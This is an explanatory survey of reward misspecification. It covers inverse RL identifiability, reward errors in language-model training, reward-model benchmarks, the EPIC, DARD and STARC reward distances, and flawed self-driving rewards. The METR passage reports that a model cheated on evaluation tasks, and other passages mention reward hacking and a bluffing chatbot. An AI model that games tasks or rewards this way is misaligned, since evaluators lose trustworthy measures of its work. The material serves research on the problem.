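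The same holds for wrong assumptions about the environment. In one of their examples, a person moves around a grid with a slippery floor. When the person tries to go right, they move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, so the two rewards produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left. An observer who wrongly believes the floor is dry cannot tell which of these opposite goals the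 person has.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person chooses tea over coffee 50.5 per cent of the time. If the true figure were 49.5 per cent, the person would prefer coffee. It takes about 10,000 observed choices to separate the two figures by two standard errors. Considering only rewards of a fixed size does not solve the problem, because a large potential-shaping term can make up most of that size while the part that affects choices stays tiny.

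Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes the wrong temperature for a Boltzmann-rational person can still infer the right policy ranking, because the error only rescales the inferred reward. The temperature sets how often the person makes mistakes.

These are worst-case results, and the worst cases occur when large rewards nearly cancel. In the detour example from the discussion of potential shaping, mistaking a discount factor of 0.99 for 0.98 changes the value of the detour by a hundredth of the potential. If the designer knows that no potential exceeds 10, the distortion is at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in a similar way, but the restricted set must still include the true reward.

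In practice, the assumptions are often more than slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that most methods assume a constant discount factor, although behavioural research suggests that people discount differently. It also cites a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them.

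Learned rewards can also be wrong when demonstrators are not very good at the task, because standard methods tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it is a common mistake. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct datasets on which the error of two standard methods never falls below a fixed size, although the data contain enough information to make it arbitrarily small. More data need not help, because the error comes from the methods' assumptions, as it does when a method rewards means as if they were ends.

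### Reward errors that help training

Ranking accuracy counts every misordered pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that this is too crude for policy-gradient training, the usual way to train a language model on a reward. They classify reward errors by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises.

| Error in the proxy | Condition | Effect on training |
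|---|---|---|
| Wrong score below the model's initial average | The answer is not the best one | Usually none |
| Wrong score for a very rare answer | The model hardly ever gives it at the start | Negligible |
| Low score for a mediocre answer | The model initially gives it more often than the best answer | Can speed up learning |
| Middling score for a bad answer | The model initially gives it more often than the best answer | Can slow learning |
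| Bad answer scores above the best one | None | Can lead to reward hacking |

The surprising case is the low score for a mediocre answer. In the simplest version of the theory, the model keeps a number for each answer, from which it computes the answer's probability. This number grows at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward).

In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. If the model starts with probabilities of 1 per cent for the best answer, 20 per cent for the mediocre one and 79 per cent for the rest, the average reward is −0.62. Each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This rate is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one, more than 17 times as fast. The model soon gives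 the mediocre answer almost every time. It then learns very slowly, because it hardly ever produces the best answer and would gain only 0.2 by switching to it.

If the proxy gives the mediocre answer −1 instead, the average reward drops to −0.98. The best answer's number now grows at 0.020, while the mediocre answer's falls at 0.004, so the model moves directly towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and answers with nothing in common. If the best and mediocre answers are similar, learning one may also help the model learn the other.

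The altered reward is still not a good way to compare finished models. It scores a model that always gives the mediocre answer (true score 0.8) no higher than one that always gives a bad answer (true score −1). By contrast, the simple reward for pressing a button could rank policies correctly but was hard to learn from.

The result on rare answers is consistent with the example of the bluffing chatbot, because it applies only to wrongly scored answers that are very rare at the start of training. The theorem limits how far reward errors can move the policy if the model's initial probability of giving such an answer is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially with training time. For example, if the largest reward error is 2, answer features have length 1 and the tolerated shift in the model's probabilities is 1 per cent, the threshold is about one in 2 million after one unit of training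 time and one in 49 billion after two. The theorem therefore does not cover a bluff that the model initially gives once in a thousand answers, which is far above either threshold.

Shang and colleagues also tested the theory on a practical question, whether to reward partial success. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit but both with the stricter reward. When it initially followed the two about equally often, either reward tended to work well. In some cases with one much easier instruction, however, the model quickly learned both with partial credit, even when the stricter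 reward failed.

### Do benchmarks predict the trained model?

If some errors matter more than others, the reward model with the highest accuracy may not train the best language model. Shang and colleagues tested this with four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and 13 reward models. They trained each language model on each reward model three times, for 156 runs in total. They treated the scores from another reward model, which they did not use for training, as the true reward and measured how much those scores rose.

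They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a modified version that doesn't count a wrong order as an error if every rejected answer scores below the language model's average, since such answers are unlikely to become more common. The modified version usually predicted the results better and led to a better choice of reward model. But the correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 for every version and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 for one language model could reflect anything from no relationship to a strong one. The low correlations across several language models, and similar results with other data and another judge, are more informative than any single correlation.

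Giving less weight to answers the language model rarely produces did not consistently improve the predictions. Shang and colleagues conclude that such answers were not the main reason for the weak correlation, at least in these experiments.

Malik and colleagues report better results for RewardBench 2. They find that its scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They describe the benchmark as only a helpful signal for training. Training works best when the reward model is built from the same model family as the language model, and results can drop considerably otherwise. The top reward model on the leaderboard may therefore be a poor choice for a particular project.

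The difference between the two uses makes sense because training changes the language model's answers. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged, so the reward model scores the kinds of answers that the designer can collect and test in advance.

Benchmarks for individual users' preferences seem to predict reward models' performance in use less well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with how well those models performed in use. A Spearman correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely.

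| Benchmark | Best-of-N sampling | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The new benchmark has the highest correlations, but the evidence is weak. All the published correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the comparison covered only six reward models. With six models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

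*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts was again a weak predictor of the trained language model's performance. A score that also counted the quality of the reasons predicted performance much better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. A reward model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring the longer answer when that answer happens to be correct, and training would then reward length. This suggests that checking the reasons is useful, but the check applies only to reward models that give them.

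None of these correlations directly measures whether a reward model ranks finished policies correctly. As with the robot arm rewards, testing that would mean scoring the same finished policies under both rewards, here the reward model and the true reward.

### Scoring finished systems

Developers also use automatic scores to compare systems after training, and the ranking depends on who or what does the scoring. In *AgensFlow*, Koenigstein (2026) tested a program that learns to divide tasks among several language models. She compared a version that started with experience from a different subject, called a warm start, with one that started with none. Both worked through the same 60 tasks in eight rounds.

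One language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results from 0 to 1 during the experiment and also supplied the quality part of the training reward. Koenigstein then had three language models from different companies, including Haiku, score the results again.

| Advantage of the warm start | One judge | Three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Last three rounds | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| All eight rounds | 0.055 | 0.003 |

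The warm start was ahead in all eight rounds with one judge, but in only five with three judges. The overall order nearly reversed. If Haiku gave the warm start the same advantage in the second scoring, the other two judges must have placed it slightly behind on average, by 0.008 in the last three rounds.

The warm start used about 21 per cent fewer tokens over the whole run. This result does not depend on the judges, because counting tokens requires no judgement of quality. A firm that wants to reduce costs still has a good reason to choose the warm start, but little reason to expect better answers from it.

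A scoring rule can change a comparison even when no judge is involved. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower when successful cheats count as failures than when they count as successes.

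METR's time-horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours". The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 16 hours under one rule for scoring cheating and above 16 hours under the other two, but Mythos Preview could still rank first under those two because its figure is a lower bound. METR does not consider any of the three GPT-5.6 Sol estimates robust. The time horizon is a benchmark score, not a training reward, so changing the rule for cheating changes the comparison without changing either system's behavior.

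## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

The result of a test on pairs of answers depends on which pairs it contains, and when a policy trained on a proxy performs badly, it can be unclear whether the reward was bad or the training failed. Several researchers have therefore tried to compare reward functions directly and express the difference as a single number. Ideally, this number is zero when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and otherwise grows with the loss that could result from using one in place of the other.

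### Why subtraction misleads

Suppose a robot can be in the street or at a customer's door, and at each step it chooses where to be next. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends at the door, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A second reward adds potential shaping to the true one, with a potential of 10 at the door and 0 in the street. A third, the arrival reward, gives 1 only for walking from the street to the door.

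| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street to street | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Street to door | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Door to street | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Door to door | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, but the arrival reward does not. A robot that starts in the street and maximizes the arrival reward will pace back and forth, which earns a true return of 5.26, when going to the door and staying there would earn 10.

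The Euclidean distance between two columns (the square root of the summed squared differences) makes the harmless change look far worse than the harmful one. The shaped reward is 13.5 away from the true reward, while the arrival reward is only 1 away. Correlation is a little better because it ignores scale and added constants, but shaping still affects it. The shaped reward's correlation with the true reward is only 0.71, although the two are equivalent, and the arrival reward's is 0.58.

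### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which removes the shaping before it correlates anything. It replaces each reward R(s,a,s′) with

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, all picked independently at random. A potential Φ(s) lowers the reward for this step by Φ(s), but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels it. The term for s′ works in the same way, and the last term only removes a constant.

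In the example, the average shaped reward is 5 for leaving the street and −5 for leaving the door. The shaped reward for the step from street to door therefore becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5. The true reward for the same step becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5, which is also 0.5.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street to street | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
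| Street to door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Door to street | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Door to door | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

Next, the user chooses a coverage distribution, which gives each possible step a weight, and computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards. The EPIC distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2).

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0 gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. At a correlation of 0.9 the distance is 0.22, and it falls to 0.1 only at a correlation of 0.98.

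With equal weight on all four steps, the shaped reward is now at distance 0 from the true reward. The arrival reward has a correlation of 0.10 with the true reward and a distance of 0.67, nearly as far as an unrelated reward. This is reasonable, since the arrival and true rewards favor the same action in the street but different actions at the door.

Mathematicians call such a distance a pseudometric. It can be zero between two different rewards, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Gleave and colleagues point out that this last property can save money when the true reward is expensive to query. If a cheap stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one.

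### EPIC's limit on regret

Let π_A and π_B be the best policies under rewards R_A and R_B. Gleave and colleagues prove that choosing π_B when R_A is the true reward costs at most

16K × ‖R_A‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the true reward. K depends on the coverage distribution. At any time, no step may be more than K times as likely under π_A or π_B as it is under the coverage distribution. If the distribution leaves out a step that one of these policies takes, no finite K exists and the guarantee disappears.

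The theorem does not depend on the environment's dynamics, so it also covers environments that nobody has tested. This generality makes the limit very loose. In the street example, K is 4 because a robot that stays at the door always takes a step that has a weight of a quarter in the coverage distribution. If we measure the size of the reward by its root mean square, 0.71, the regret limit is about 300, even though no policy can lose more than 10. To guarantee a regret below 1, the EPIC distance would have to be about 0.002, which means a correlation above 0.99999.

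### Does a small distance predict good training?

The distance can be informative in practice even where the limit is not. Gleave and colleagues tested it in PointMaze, a simulation in which an agent steers a point around a wall to a goal. They learned four rewards from synthetic data and wrote a fifth, Mirage, to make the method fail. They then trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns below are true returns, and higher (less negative) is better.

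| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
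| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The EPIC distance separates the two useful learned rewards from the two useless ones, but it is less good at distinguishing between the useful ones. The reward fitted to comparisons is further from the true reward, yet it gave the better result in the new maze. With only four learned rewards, the experiment shows that EPIC can detect a large fault but provides little evidence about small differences.

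The two adversarial rewards came from a method that trains a reward and an imitating policy against each other. The imitating policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, so anyone judging the rewards by these policies would have accepted both. However, new policies trained on the finished rewards failed.

Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than the goal. An agent that moves at random rarely reaches this spot, and an expert almost never does. The distance is 0.017 with coverage from random movement and below 0.001 with coverage from the expert. Only a mixture of the two policies reveals the fault, because it often gets around the wall and then wanders. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible steps for this reason, and note that any test that treats the reward as a black box can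 evaluate it only on the steps it samples.

They also tried the simpler method of correlating the total rewards of whole episodes. In a task with random starting positions, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, because shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the total, and that potential varied between episodes.

EPIC is also faster than training policies. In another simple task, 25 comparisons took 17 seconds with a quick version and just under two hours with the full version. Training policies on the five rewards, with three runs each, would have taken about four hours.

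### Impossible steps and DARD

EPIC's averages pair every state with every other state, including pairs that no single step can connect. This is harmless for a hand-written reward formula, but a learned reward is not trained on impossible steps, such as a robot crossing a room instantly, so its values for them may be meaningless.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, to avoid this. It keeps the correlation and the final formula but changes the conversion to

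C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)].

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. A model of the environment supplies both. The last term can still pair states that aren't connected by a single step, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′, but such states are usually close together.

To show the difference between EPIC and DARD, Wulfe and colleagues wrote a reward that matched the shaped true reward on possible steps and returned random noise on impossible ones. In a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true reward was 0.64 with EPIC and 0 with DARD. A policy trained on this reward did as well as one trained on the shaped true reward.

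In a simulated robot arm task, a policy trained on a reward fitted to labels earned a return of 82.3, close to the 82.4 from the true reward. A policy trained on a reward fitted to comparisons earned 32.8. With coverage from random movement, EPIC gave distances to the true reward of 0.182 for the label-fitted reward and 0.165 for the comparison-fitted one, so it ranked the worse reward as closer. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, although the gap is small for such a large difference in return. With coverage from an expert, the DARD distances were 0.184 and 0.251, so distances are comparable only within one coverage distribution.

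DARD requires a model of the environment, and its results apply only while the environment behaves in the same way. Learned models worked nearly as well as exact ones in these two small tasks. DARD was poorly suited to tasks with short time steps and smoothly changing rewards. In such tasks, all the steps available from a state earn almost the same reward, so the conversion subtracts most of the signal and leaves the noise. Wulfe and colleagues, who report this problem, give no limit on regret.

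### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank policies the same way, for given dynamics and a given discount factor. Such rewards can differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states, and the STARC distances remove all three differences. EPIC and DARD do not remove redistribution.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that all work in the same way. The user first canonicalises each reward, which means replacing it with one standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution. One formula for this is

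c(R)(s,a,s′) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the next state under the real dynamics and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the two V terms cancel it.

The user then divides each result by its length to remove differences of scale, and measures the distance between the two normalised results. With Euclidean length, this distance lies between 0 and 2.

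For the robot in the street, this formula gives the same converted table as EPIC, because every step is possible and a random policy is equally likely to go to either place. The true column has length 1 and the arrival column has length 0.50. After each column is divided by its length, they are 1.34 apart, exactly twice the EPIC distance of 0.67. STARC also allows each group of equivalent rewards to be represented by its smallest member, which gives a distance of 1.36. The STARC distance therefore depends on which version the user chooses.

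Policies can be represented as points and a reward as a direction. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC distance is then equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two rewards after removing the parts of each that don't affect how policies compare. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule depends on the same kind of angle.

### Soundness and completeness

A distance is sound if a small value guarantees that the proxy can do little harm. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward, and let the range be the gap between the best and worst values of J₁ over all policies. Soundness means that whenever the proxy ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

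J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range × distance,

with one constant U for all pairs of rewards in the environment.

A distance is complete if a large value guarantees that serious harm is possible. For some pair of policies that the proxy ranks in this way,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range × distance,

with a positive constant L. Without this lower bound, a harmless proxy might look dangerous and the designer might reject it for no reason.

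Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any other distance with both properties agrees with it up to constant factors. They conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. But two distances that agree up to constant factors can still rank two proxies differently by how close they are to the true reward, and the theorems do not guarantee that U and L are close together.

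EPIC distance gives no lower bound on regret, because it can be positive when regret is zero. Suppose a robot earns reward only when it throws a parcel from the gate. One reward function gives 1 wherever the parcel lands, and another gives 1 if it lands on the porch and 2 if it lands in the hedge. Whatever the chance of each landing, throwing has a positive expected reward and everything else earns 0, so both functions rank policies by how often they throw. Optimizing either function therefore causes no regret under the other, but the EPIC distance between them is positive if the coverage distribution includes every step.

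Gleave and colleagues had already shown that no distance that ignores the dynamics can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on that state, all policies earn the same expected reward, so even opposite rewards cause no regret. STARC gets its lower bound by taking the dynamics as given, so a STARC distance computed for one environment does not apply to another. A designer who expects the environment to change has a reason to report EPIC as well.

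Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC is not sound in their sense, even though it limits regret. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000 for an impossible step, and on every possible step one is the negative of the other, so they rank policies in opposite orders. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible step, the correlation is close to 1 and the EPIC distance is close to 0. Gleave and colleagues' limit on regret still holds because it is proportional to the size of the reward, including the 1,000 that no policy can earn. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be compared with the range of returns that policies can achieve. This seems right for choosing between policies, since a loss of 1 is small when that range is 1,000 but is the largest possible loss when the range is 1.

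Impossible steps can also distort DARD. Skalse and colleagues give an environment with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle. Two reward functions that are 0 on all possible steps and differ only on impossible ones still have a positive DARD distance.

### Comparing the distances

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated regret using only the best policies under each reward function.

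| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, straight-line length | 0.856 |
| STARC, sum of absolute values | 0.873 |

When the researchers held the other choices fixed, STARC's conversion beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 cases. The way they measured length also mattered. EPIC's conversion had a correlation of only 0.052 when they measured length and distance by the largest single entry. The result favours STARC, but it comes from environments small enough for exact calculation and rewards that nobody designed.

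Their test on a simulated robot arm shows what happens when the distance has to come from samples.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated STARC distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The order is as expected, but the first distance should be 0. Skalse and colleagues think the estimate is too high because it adds up absolute values, so noise always increases it. They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards. It is a more serious problem for a designer who wants to use the upper bound on regret, because a perfect proxy could produce an estimate of 0.90.

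### Too few samples

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) examines what happens when the data contain only a small part of the possible steps. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps between pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400.

One experiment added random shaping to a constant reward in a simulated environment with eight states. When the sample included every step, EPIC's conversion removed the shaping completely. Across 1,000 simulations, the converted value for one step had a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the steps were missing and 7.36 when 77 per cent were missing. The error arises because the usual estimate divides a sum of rewards by the number of steps the sum should include, even when many are missing.

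Nyanhongo and colleagues propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which adds four more averages to the conversion and relies mainly on steps that resemble the data. They report that it outperformed EPIC and DARD when data were sparse, including when they corrected the estimates or filled the gaps by regression. In one test, they checked whether rewards inferred from the same agent were closer together than rewards from different agents. This test is useful for classifying agents, but it does not measure regret.

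The extra averages make DARD and SRRD slower to compute than EPIC. With two batches of 1,000 samples, EPIC needs on the order of a million calculations, while DARD and SRRD need on the order of a billion. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that STARC's formula uses V, and that computing V iteratively is about as hard as the policy training these distances were meant to avoid. But estimating V for one fixed policy is easier than finding the best policy, and it avoids the risk that the search fails.

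### Distance from which reward?

All these methods need a second reward to compare with. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes them as particularly suitable when a dataset already contains the true rewards. Most projects lack such a dataset, though benchmarks often provide one. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses EPIC distance as a training objective for robot rewards. A reward trained this way needs another test, because training will lower the distance on the sampled steps even if the reward is wrong elsewhere.

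Gleave and colleagues suggest that a designer without a true reward can still look for clusters among rewards learned by different methods, since rewards that several methods produce are more likely to be right. This fails when the methods share a mistake. If they all use the wrong discount factor, for example, they may produce similar but wrong rewards. Comparing a reward with human judgements does not require a written true reward.

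A reference reward may also be the wrong target. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the EPIC distance between rewards written by language models and the tasks' reference rewards. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, against 0.65 for random rewards, so the written rewards had something in common with the references. Among the written rewards, however, distance hardly predicted the benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks. Five rounds of revision also did not bring the rewards closer to the references. Across 40 combinations of method and task on the robot arm, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten.

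This is consistent with the PointMaze results, where the method separated good rewards from useless ones. With mixed coverage, the distances of the learned rewards there ranged from 0.026 to 0.894, whereas the written rewards all lay in a much narrower band. The robot-arm score also counted successes, while the reference reward was a detailed formula for guiding training, so a reward could serve the task well without resembling the formula. The researchers also sampled steps only from a competent policy, and such narrow coverage doesn't show how a reward scores unusual behaviour, as happened with Mirage.

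### A worst case may not be your case

Soundness and completeness concern the worst pair among all policies. In the street example, that pair is much worse than the result of training on the arrival reward. A robot that stays at the door earns a true return of 10 and an arrival return of 1. Another robot moves from the street to the door with a probability of 11 per cent at each step, always goes back at once, and earns 1 under both rewards. The two robots have the same arrival return, but choosing the second loses 9 of a possible 10 in true return. A robot trained to maximise the arrival reward would lose only 4.74.

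For a fixed pair of policies, a designer can pick the wrong policy when the distance between the written and true rewards is small, and the right one when it is large. In the example of the two delivery robots, each reward has two weights, 1 for a delivery and −w for a breakage, and the distance √((1 − ρ)/2) can be computed by replacing ρ with the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. If the true penalty for a breakage is 2.6 and the designer writes 2.4, the distance is 0.014 and the designer picks the wrong robot. If the true penalty is 2.4 and the designer writes 1, the distance is 0.19, fourteen times as large, but the designer picks the right robot. The choice depends on whether the written and true penalties are on the same side of 2.5, where the robots tie, and the distance doesn't measure that.

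## Checking a reward against human judgements

People can judge that crashing is worse than staying parked even if they don't know how many points to deduct for a crash. Designers can use such judgements to test a reward when they have no true reward to compare it with. They collect examples of behaviour, ask people to rank them from best to worst, and check whether the reward ranks them the same way.

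### A crash or a parked car

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applies this test to published rewards for self-driving cars. The researchers reviewed 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They arbitrarily chose ten to study closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so the researchers wrote to the authors for missing details.

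They then compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, since collisions appear to be impossible in the tenth task. Under seven of the nine, the trip that ends in a crash earns a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven was written for a racing video game, where road-safety standards do not apply.

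One reward that fails this check comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracts up to 2 points for leaving the lane. It also subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which runs from 0 to 1, so the largest collision penalty cancels only 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that drives 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h and is then wrecked in the wrong lane earns about 501 points (500 + 3 − 2), while a parked car earns 0.

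Another of the seven rewards penalises the car for every second below its desired speed. A parked car scores −3,711 by the time limit, and the crash scores 175. The collision penalty is 50, but even with a penalty of 3,000, the crash would score higher than staying parked.

The researchers calculated these returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers discount during training. Discounting can make a crash look even less serious. In the CARLA example, the crash comes after about 300 steps, so at γ = 0.99 its penalty keeps only 5 per cent of its weight.

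*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* also found that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded driving habits as well as results. One publication penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Rewarding results can also conflict with people's preferences. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. The researchers would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

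### How many trips are worth a crash?

Two rewards ranked the parked car above a certain crash, but a real driver only risks crashing. To find out how much risk a reward accepts, let A be the crash, B the parked car and C a successful trip. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which the reward scores the gamble and the parked car equally:

G(B) = p·G(C) + (1 − p)·G(A).

Rearranging gives

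p/(1 − p) = [G(B) − G(A)] / [G(C) − G(B)],

which is the number of successful trips per crash at which driving scores the same as staying parked.

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. If a crossing takes 4 seconds, success earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a crash halfway earns −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second time limit earns −1. The ratio is therefore 9.1/1.8 = 5.06, which makes p equal to 0.83, so a car that crashes on one crossing in seven scores higher on average than a car that never moves.

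A crossing is about 20 metres long, and a crash ends it halfway, so the indifference point corresponds to (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision. The other reward, for driving through a crowd, gives 1.02 km. (The published calculation prints a crash return of −516, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The distance of 1.02 km follows from the full penalty, which gives about −2,342.)

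According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would count as acceptable under even the stricter reward. The comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and the car in the crowd moves at less than 5 km/h. But these differences would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 2,000.

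The formula also shows how large the penalty would have to be. The drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km per collision, which equals 100,000 crossings of the intersection. To require that level of safety, the collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. One objection is that an unskilled agent would then learn never to move. The researchers suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

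The indifference point depends on the score for staying parked as well as the crash penalty. The intersection task has a time limit of 60 seconds instead of 20 when obstacles block the driver's view. A parked car then loses 3 points, and the indifference point falls to about 0.05 km per collision, although the crash penalty is the same.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues combine many comparisons into one score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person orders a set of trajectories, and the reward orders the same set by return. Let P be the number of pairs on which the two orders agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ the pairs that tie only in the person's order. The coefficient is

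(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

This is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

Five trajectories form ten pairs. Suppose that 7 agree, 2 disagree and 1 is tied only under the reward. The coefficient is then

(7 − 2) / √[(7 + 2 + 1)(7 + 2)] = 5/√90 = 0.53.

The score would be 0.60 if the reward broke the tie correctly and 0.40 if it broke it wrongly. Without ties, the coefficient can be converted directly to ranking accuracy, so a score of 0.60 means that the reward and the human judgements agree on 80 per cent of pairs.

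The items can also be probability distributions over trajectories. In the earlier driving example (10 for a safe trip, 0 for a parked car and −50 for a crash), the fourth item is the driver who crashes on one trip in ten. The reward wrongly ranks this driver above the parked car but orders the other five pairs correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the coefficient. Potential shaping also leaves it unchanged if the two behaviours in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, shaping can reverse the pair's ranking. Suppose one trajectory starts in the street and returns 5, and another starts at the customer's door and returns 8. If the street has a potential of 0 and the door 10, shaping subtracts these from the returns, so the first stays at 5 and the second falls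 to −2.

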